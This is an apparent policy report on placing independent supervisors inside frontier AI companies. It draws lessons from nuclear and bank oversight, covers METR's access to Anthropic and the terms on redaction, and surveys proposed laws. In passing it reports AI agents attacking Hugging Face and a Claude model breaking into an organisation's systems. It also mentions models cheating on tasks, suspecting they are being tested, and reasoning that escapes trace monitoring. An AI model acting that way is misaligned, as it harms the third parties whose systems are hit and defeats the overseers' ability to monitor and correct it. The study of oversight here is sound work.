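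Supervisors at a large bank spend most of their time on the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports it sends them about its lines of business, risks and internal controls. They also meet regularly with people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists, and might ask a manager how they became comfortable with a particular decision. Less often, they study one subject in depth, following a plan they draw up each year. They generally assess how well the bank manages its risks rather than the risks themselves, but they examine the underlying data if a question is especially important or the bank's account looks misleading.

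Bank supervisors have broad legal powers. They can demand almost any document, and can require a bank's staff to do business only on company email and phones so that there is a record to inspect. Wills points out that supervisors can also evaluate new products before a bank offers them.

After an examination, supervisors rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The usual rating system, CAMELS, is named after the six things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. If something needs fixing, supervisors issue a "matter requiring attention" or, in urgent cases, a "matter requiring immediate attention". These orders are private and can concern anything from a bank's finances to its succession planning, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*. A bank that doesn't comply may face a formal enforcement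 order or a fine.

The ratings and private orders are confidential. Secrecy makes banks more willing to share information and keeps a bad rating from scaring depositors into withdrawing their money. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing when a bank has ignored a warning. The NRC's quarterly reports on nuclear plants, by contrast, are public.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*, if examiners have rated a bank's internal audit function satisfactory, they should also generally accept its auditors' conclusion that a problem has been fixed. This saves time but relies on the auditors having checked the work, and auditors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant praised a cleaning job they had not inspected.

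### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its deposits came largely from venture-backed technology companies and 94 per cent were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money together at the first sign of trouble. According to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

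The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. In a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did identify. Barr also blamed looser rules adopted in 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision, KQED reported.

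A second review, by the consultancy Starling, puts more of the blame on the supervisors and less on the rules. Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's old job, announced its preliminary findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. Some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right, and it was not clear who had the authority to decide. Starling found that neither the rule changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had caused the delays.

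Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the review appeared to "rewrite history", and had earlier objected to Starling's connections to Quarles. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews had concluded. The preliminary report therefore offers a new judgment on the case but little new evidence, which is another reason for caution.

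In October Bowman added that supervisors had issued 54 private orders to SVB from 2019 until it failed, and that none addressed its central interest-rate and liquidity risks. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports the speech. Her claim seems to conflict with Barr's testimony to Congress in March 2023 that supervisors had made six findings about the bank's liquidity management near the end of 2021 and one about its interest-rate modelling in November 2022. Perhaps Bowman meant that in those findings supervisors asked the bank for better stress tests, plans and models, but did not tell it to reduce the risk itself. If so, SVB could have done everything its supervisors asked and still failed.

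The two reviews agree more about whether supervisors saw the problem than the political argument about them suggests. Both found that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and did not force the bank to deal with them. At Davis-Besse the failure came at an earlier stage, because the inspectors who knew about the leak never considered it serious. Neither failure happened mainly because the company had kept officials out.

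The Federal Reserve has since introduced monthly reports that let examiners raise unresolved concerns directly with senior officials. It is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each under one accountable leader, while leaving examiners with their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). These changes address confusion about who decides, but they may do less about the fear of acting. Earlier in 2026, Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported that some examiners had been sidelined after banks complained to Bowman about them.

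### Whether inspectors need a desk on site

Michael Bennett, who has argued for supervising frontier AI developers along these lines, thinks people pay too much attention to whether inspectors are based on site. He calls the model "dedicated continuous supervision". It is continuous because officials keep receiving information and can ask for more at any time. It is dedicated because particular officials stay with one company long enough to learn its technology, culture and important people. A permanent office on site is the extreme form of dedication, and Bennett would let each regulator decide whether one is practical.

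Bennett thinks stationing inspectors at nuclear plants makes sense because so much of the danger is in physical equipment. Bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, though the OCC in the United States usually stations people at banks anyway, while British regulators usually don't. Bennett expects AI oversight to be more like bank supervision, but when officials need to study a model's inner workings, they should probably do so at the company for security reasons.

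Even in nuclear power, the Davis-Besse case gives his view some support. Much of the important evidence was on paper or film, including the photographs, the laboratory result and the company's reports on the deposits. An official in another city who had read all of it might have done better than a resident inspector who remembered white crystals. But the regional managers, who worked in another city, knew less than the residents and didn't act either. The British example shows that bank supervisors can work without a permanent desk at the bank, but not that they catch as many problems that way.

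Having an inspector on site may matter more to employees with a concern to report. An employee with a half-formed worry may be more willing to mention it to an inspector they see every week than to write to a federal agency. At Davis-Besse, someone had a concern about how thoroughly staff had cleaned the reactor vessel head, and the plant's own complaints programme apparently never processed it.

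### How far the comparison extends to AI

An inspector would learn little by walking around an AI company's building, because the evidence about a model is mostly in test results, logs, code and what staff say to each other. Reading the company's internal problem reports is the part of a nuclear inspector's routine that would transfer most easily. But a plant like Davis-Besse produces thousands of these reports a year, and the one that mattered there looked minor in summary. An AI inspector would therefore need the right to open the full record and enough time to do so.

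Nuclear and bank supervisors also have agreed-upon measures of risk. Engineers estimate how likely a reactor's core is to suffer damage, and banks calculate how much they might lose in a bad period. AI developers have no agreed-upon way to measure how safe a model is. Like Wills, Bennett takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. He may be right, but SVB suggests that supervisors with discretion may hesitate to use it. Some bank supervisors would not act without certainty even when they had a balance sheet to work from, and AI supervisors will find it harder still to act because they will rarely be certain.

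Numerical limits would not be enough on their own. Regional NRC staff said they were not worried about Davis-Besse partly because the leak stayed below the legal limit. After May 1999 it ran at 0.1 to 0.3 gallons per minute, and the agency's new indicator would have flagged it only at 0.5. A more useful rule for AI might say what officials must do when they see something they can't explain, such as a model reaching the internet when it should not. It could require them to tell a senior colleague the same day and get a written explanation from the company within a week. Officials could then report the event without first having to prove it was dangerous.

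Monitoring AI developers would require a much shorter timetable than either industry uses. Davis-Besse showed signs of a leak for more than three years, and SVB's supervisors had at least nine months of warning. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face. A yearly examination plan or a quarterly report could have missed the whole episode, and even a monthly report to senior officials might have arrived too late to help. The NRC gave Davis-Besse nearly seven extra weeks at the company's request, about as long as OpenAI's entire warning period.

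AI inspectors would have less reason for secrecy than bank examiners do. A leaked rating can destroy a bank that might otherwise have survived, because depositors may all demand their money at once. An AI developer could lose customers over a critical report, but it would be unlikely to close within two days. AI inspectors would have to protect model weights and security details, as nuclear inspectors protect information about plant security. They could publish their other findings every few months, as the NRC does, so that outsiders could see whether the company had responded.

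The feature of AI best suited to this kind of supervision is its small number of companies. The United States has more than 50 nuclear power plants but only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could afford a team for each and also ask them all the same question. Bank supervisors learned to question banks together after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics faulted them for studying each bank alone and missing the risks that connected them. The NRC used the same approach in its 2001 request about nozzles. Even without inspectors in their offices, a supervisor could have required every developer to search its records after the Hugging Face attack, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

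## What outside evaluators inside AI companies have been allowed to see

Developers have good reasons to keep secret some of what an inspector would want to see. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, an evaluation nonprofit, roughly the access an employee has. The terms show what one developer will share with outsiders when no law requires it to, and what it withholds.

### The evidence a monitor needs

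A monitor would probably begin with the company's full internal risk reviews. Developers often remove material from these before publishing them, and the reviews' conclusions may depend on what was removed. Incident reports matter just as much, including those that staff looked at and set aside, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of 27 June.

Training records show what data a model learned from and what behaviour the developer rewarded. Without them, an evaluator may see that a model cheats on its tasks but will struggle to work out why, or whether the next model will too. Compute records show how the company divided its computing power among projects. They could reveal an undisclosed large training run, and would be among the best ways to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

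Evaluators also need to use the models, including versions without refusal training, which the government's testers at CAISI often get. They want the reasoning traces too, which are the text a model produces while it works through a problem. A trace may show that the model suspected a test or knew it was breaking a rule, but this evidence may be getting weaker. TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* describes unease in OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra about a gradual loss of control over these traces.

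Logs of internal use record what the company's own agents did and which systems they reached. These logs would contain evidence of most incidents like those of 2026, but someone would have to search for it. A monitor also needs to talk freely with staff, who know which results worried them and which questions nobody has asked.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

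### What could leak, and how to limit it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are better reasons to control what a monitor takes away or publishes than to stop a monitor from looking, and the precautions differ with the material.

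| Evidence | What a leak could do | How to limit access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk reviews | Show attackers which safeguards are weak | Evaluators read the full text on company devices; the public gets a redacted copy |
| Incident reports | Identify victims or expose security holes | Evaluators see them at once but publish after repairs, without names |
| Training records | Show rivals how to build a better model | Evaluators can read the relevant records but not copy them |
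| Models without refusal training | Help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon | Evaluators use the model over a monitored connection |
| Reasoning traces | Let rivals train their own models on them | Evaluators search and read them on company systems, with no bulk export |
| Logs of internal use | Expose users' data or staff's private messages | Software strips out personal data and flags records for evaluators to open |
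| Compute records | Reveal business plans and unreleased models | Evaluators see exact figures but publish only totals or rates of growth |
| Conversations with staff | Disclose any of the above | Both sides agree in advance which subjects to exclude and who must keep what confidential |

The theft of a model's weights would be the most damaging loss, because the thief could then run the model without any safeguards. Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, since they can test a model while its weights stay on the company's servers.

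Attackers may also steal from an AI company through an outside evaluator. METR (2026) says that its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. But METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Issuing the AI company's own laptops to evaluators, as Anthropic has done, should reduce this risk because less material has to leave the company's network.

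Some precautions would make a monitor less useful. If evaluators saw only growth rates for computing, they could not tell whether the company had left a project out of the total. If the company's own software chose which logs to flag, they would depend on that software's settings. A monitor therefore needs to see the data behind a summary at least occasionally, even if the public never can.

### The September promise and the White House accord

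Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. Researchers had been leaving the company and criticising it in public. TecnoAndroid reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had written three days earlier that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work can keep up.

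His two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents could do without instructions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months such agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

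Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Neither kind of agreement would be worth much if nobody could check compliance, so he put evaluators first. They would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify that a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Their work would cover the training process as well as finished models.

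Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. Amodei called the access "permanent" in a post reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). According to TecnoAndroid, the evaluators were to publish their reports without editorial control, and Anthropic could not redact conclusions just because they were unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea good and said that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In late September President Trump presented a voluntary agreement that Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories.

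The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which is much less than Amodei asked for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Under that wording, a company could apparently hire a firm for an occasional audit without stationing anyone on site. The same article says that questions about evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines remained unanswered. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

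### The terms METR received

Anthropic announced on 15 October that the METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

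Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which has near-employee access and similar publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

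Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the redactions, as long as it does not reveal the material. CNA says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News lists the same three as things that Anthropic can have removed from a publication.

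If METR cannot see this material at all, excluding customer data probably matters least, since an embedded team's main purpose is to study what happens inside the company. Legal privilege could be a bigger obstacle. After a serious incident, a company may have lawyers direct the investigation, which could make some of the most useful documents privileged. Excluding the model's architecture, or design, protects a valuable trade secret, but design changes can also affect safety. For example, some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and an evaluator who relied on reasoning traces would need to know about that.

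The October terms fulfil most of the September promise. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an unfavourable conclusion. But the power to remove evidence is still a form of editorial control, because readers are less likely to believe a criticism without the facts behind it. METR's right to object publicly only partly offsets this, because METR can say that a redaction was unjustified but can't show why.

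Anthropic seems to have wanted more control than it ended up with. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable influence over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had published its proposals the day before the announcement. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says they included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access.

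By mid-October OpenAI had not got as far. It said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. It had already let outsiders in for particular tasks, including investigating the Hugging Face attack, and METR has tested the internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic for short periods. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, which ran for about a month early in the year, before the accord. For the other signatories, the accord was so far mostly a statement of intent.

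### What access has revealed

One of the clearest benefits of outside evaluation came before the METR team began working on site at Anthropic. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that its July search for break-ins had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the discovery, which led to a much larger search of 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's staff found the incident because they had to prepare records for an outside group, and a legal duty to hand over records might have the same effect.

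METR also published work on Anthropic this autumn from separate, earlier engagements. On 20 October it published a review of the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on whether misaligned models could do serious harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they read only the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had started before the embedding and did not have the access that came with it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

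METR agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers learned this just by reading an unredacted document, whereas California's officials receive a summary under SB 53.

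On 5 November METR published the results of a much deeper study. It examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed was due to the company's use of AI in its own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's description of what it saw. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, counts of code changes, staff surveys and internal analyses. It also interviewed key staff about 15 times. The interviews covered a broad range of subjects agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR wanted because it judged the information too sensitive.

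METR relied heavily on an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests into one measure of capability. Since October 2025 the index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

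Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Model 4 finished training in September or October. An evaluator who had to wait for releases would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

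METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from using AI, but called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, staff who used the latest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't necessarily make a faster company. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and did not yet replace them.

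The main finding could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving unusually fast, and progress in the earlier period may have been slower than normal. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no good evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Even with extensive access, an evaluator's conclusions can depend on how many follow-up questions it has time to ask.

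### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said this left the public relying on its judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic had broader redaction rights in this study than with the embedded team, since it could redact anything not already public. METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

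Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that the study was separate from the embedding and had begun well before it.

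McCandlish's argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same one. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the report came out, so it had strong reasons to care about what the report contained. It is hard to say which findings it would have preferred, because a finding that its research had doubled in pace might attract investors as easily as it alarmed regulators.

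A regulator could read the evidence without settling this question. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks it should ask for the full METR report as well. Officials with a legal right to documents could read the 100 pages and check whether METR's conclusions followed from the data, without making trade secrets public. At present, only people who work for METR or Anthropic can do this.

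The embedded team's narrower terms might have protected more of the report from removal, because figures on training efficiency, though sensitive, are not obviously customer data, privileged advice or model architecture. If Anthropic can still remove such figures under the new terms, those categories are fairly broad in practice. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains nothing from the embedded team, so the terms had not yet been tested publicly.

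METR's findings do not oblige Anthropic to do anything either. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning of rapid acceleration. METR also said the public version of the August report understated how much acceleration was under way.

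Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without treating that threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that after METR's report the company could not be confident that its models weren't speeding up its research to that extent. He acknowledged that METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model than the one on sale, though he thought the two were reasonably close in capability. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it both set the threshold and decided whether it had been crossed, and METR could only publish its disagreement.

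Persuasion had worked better in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it said it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. A company that wants its reviewers' approval will often correct a weak argument, but it has much less reason to concede a point that would trigger costly safeguards.

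### Six people and a revocable invitation

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the METR arrangement but doubted that six people could keep up with a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that a team with an employee's access also gets an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of its time reading them. He would treat the six as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models improve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic in the same article and hoped that other developers would do the same.

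The November study supports Krell's concern. METR took 11 weeks to investigate a single subject, with regular help from two researchers it considered Anthropic's best informed on that subject. The embedded team's task includes safety practices, incidents and alignment during training. A nuclear plant may have fewer resident inspectors than METR's team has members, but the NRC's regional specialists support them. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks were about three times the size of METR's.

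A small team can still do useful work if it chooses its questions well. For example, it can follow a few decisions from the first test result to the final approval. But six people cannot assure the public that nothing is wrong elsewhere in the company, and others may mistake their presence for that assurance.

SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, objects more fundamentally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The piece appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the terms do not remove the objection about revocable authority. ECO's *A outra metade da "fronteira" da IA*, a Portuguese opinion article, similarly points out that any company can leave a private arrangement when it suits the company.

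Anthropic would find it hard to end the arrangement outright, because it has called the access permanent and journalists would immediately ask what METR had been about to find. It would be easier to reduce access gradually, by moving a project to a system the evaluators can't use or by declining one request at a time. METR has said its report will openly describe the scope and limits of its work, which should make such reductions harder to hide, but METR might not know about a project that nobody had mentioned to it.

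The tiers could also make evaluators more cautious. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid displeasing the company it is evaluating. An inspector with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

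### Whether staff can speak freely

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October, while it was negotiating with outside assessors. A spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", Formosa Deportiva reports. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

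The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI described a "breach of trust", said an investigation had established the violations, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he considered talking to METR his job. All three researchers disputed the company's account and accused it of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

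The two accounts may be more compatible than they sound, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information it needs, especially if the company has not said clearly what staff may share. A company also has to be able to discipline people who mishandle its secrets. The case does show that contact with an evaluator can become part of a dispute that ends with someone losing their job, even at a company whose chief executive has endorsed embedded evaluators.

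The effect on other staff may not depend on who was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, and OpenAI says it remains committed to working with independent safety organisations. But an employee with only a vague concern, like the one about the message board in May, has little to gain by mentioning it to an outsider and may now consider it a serious risk.

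Anthropic's instruction to treat the METR team like colleagues should help, because it tells staff that they may talk. The private interviews METR has proposed would help more. Neither legally protects employees if the company later decides they said too much. SB 53 protects staff who take certain concerns to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, but METR is neither. If the embedded evaluator were a public official, lawmakers could extend the same protection to informal conversations with the evaluator.

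## Proposals to require inspectors inside AI companies by law

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. During 2026, politicians, companies and researchers proposed several plans to make such access a legal requirement, but none has become law. Three would put people on site. Hungary wants a team of European experts to join companies' work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. A proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside developers in both countries. The best-known American bills rely instead on private evaluators or a new federal board.

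| Proposal | Who checks the company | People on site | Who could stop work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team | Vetted EU experts | Yes | The team | Informal discussion paper |
| Amodei's five principles | Independent evaluators | Yes | The government | Outline for a law |
| Whole-Lab Inspection | US and Chinese inspectors | Yes | The two governments | Published idea |
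| Frontier Act | Licensed private verifiers | No | The Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators, no licence needed | No | A court, if the government proves its case | Leaked, never introduced |
| Schatz–Warner bill | A federal AI Safety Board | None reported | None reported | Introduced in the Senate |

### Plans that put people on site

The Hungarian government published its discussion paper in October 2026. Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, said the proposed Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) would have EU experts join companies' work on the most advanced systems during development and testing, the news site 444 reported. The experts would assess the risks and could slow or halt development of any model they judged dangerous.

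*Politico για Anthropic*, Newsbomb's account of Politico's reporting, says that companies would have to accept the evaluators. According to another account, caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, Hungary wants governments to vet the evaluators and give them security clearance in advance. Hungary also wants a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

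FAST would have more power than the inspectors at American nuclear plants, who report faults to managers and let them decide whether to shut down. Letting the team halt a model itself could save time in an emergency, but it would also remove a check on an expert who was wrong. These accounts do not specify how large a company must be before it has to admit the team, what the experts must find before they halt a model, or what happens if the company refuses. Refusal is a serious possibility because most frontier developers are American.

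Hungary's paper has no legislative standing, since only the European Commission can normally propose an EU law. Other governments have supported its aims more clearly than its method. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, several EU ministers called for an international agreement on AI safety when they met in Brussels on 1 December, but the Polish minister stressed investment and the German minister wanted Europe to catch up in building advanced models. Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. A public testing laboratory could do this without stationing anyone at a company.

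Tanács saw similar ideas in an essay that Amodei had published the day before the meeting, but said that governments must take over from companies' voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, agrees that voluntary steps are not enough, and offers an early outline of a law based on five principles. Common Dreams (2026) summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
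- Independent testers would check models, and the government could block any that it judged unsafe.
- Embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access".
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Amodei wants the third principle to apply to all frontier AI companies. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes him as saying that the evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate, and verify that they worked as described. This is broader than the compliance audit that Illinois requires. The evaluators could not issue orders, and the outline is not yet a bill with penalties for companies that shut them out. A bill would have to specify what a company may withhold, which is the weakest part of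 METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law that slowed every developer would keep Anthropic from losing ground by delaying alone, which is also the usual argument for a law rather than voluntary promises.

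Whole-Lab Inspection would give inspectors the widest access. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (August 2026), presents it as a way for the United States and China to check that both are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Inspectors from both countries would work alongside staff at frontier developers and data centres. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and get read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The companies already keep most of these records, and the inspectors could use AI agents to search them.

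Governments could then enforce detailed limits, such as restricting how long AI agents work without supervision, or forbidding training that makes a model generally more capable while allowing training that makes it safer. Inspectors would start with the jobs using the most computing power and check what each was for. To find secret projects, the two countries would compare chip manufacturers' production and sales records with the computing power companies had declared, and examine satellite images and electricity use.

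The commentary covers refusal by a country more fully than refusal by a company. If China or the United States withdrew access, the other could fall back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs to slow its rival's AI development. But the commentary also warns that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict, and gives that risk as one reason to agree on a slowdown in the first place.

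Its answer on trade secrets is not very convincing either. It argues that spies and departing employees already take so much out of AI companies that inspectors would make little difference. But an inspector could read nearly all of a company's secrets, while a spy usually gets only some of them, and each side would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed. Anthropic would not let METR publish figures that might help rivals go faster, so it would hardly welcome Chinese officials reading its code.

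The commentary's argument about feasibility is stronger. Large training runs are hard to hide from someone who can read the computing records, and American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Research is harder to inspect than warheads, because an inspector would have to judge whether a set of training data made a model safer or just more capable. The United States could still try inspections at home first, using only its own staff.

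### Bills that rely on records

The most detailed American bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Like California's law, it covers any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It then adds duties for two tiers of larger developers. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license.

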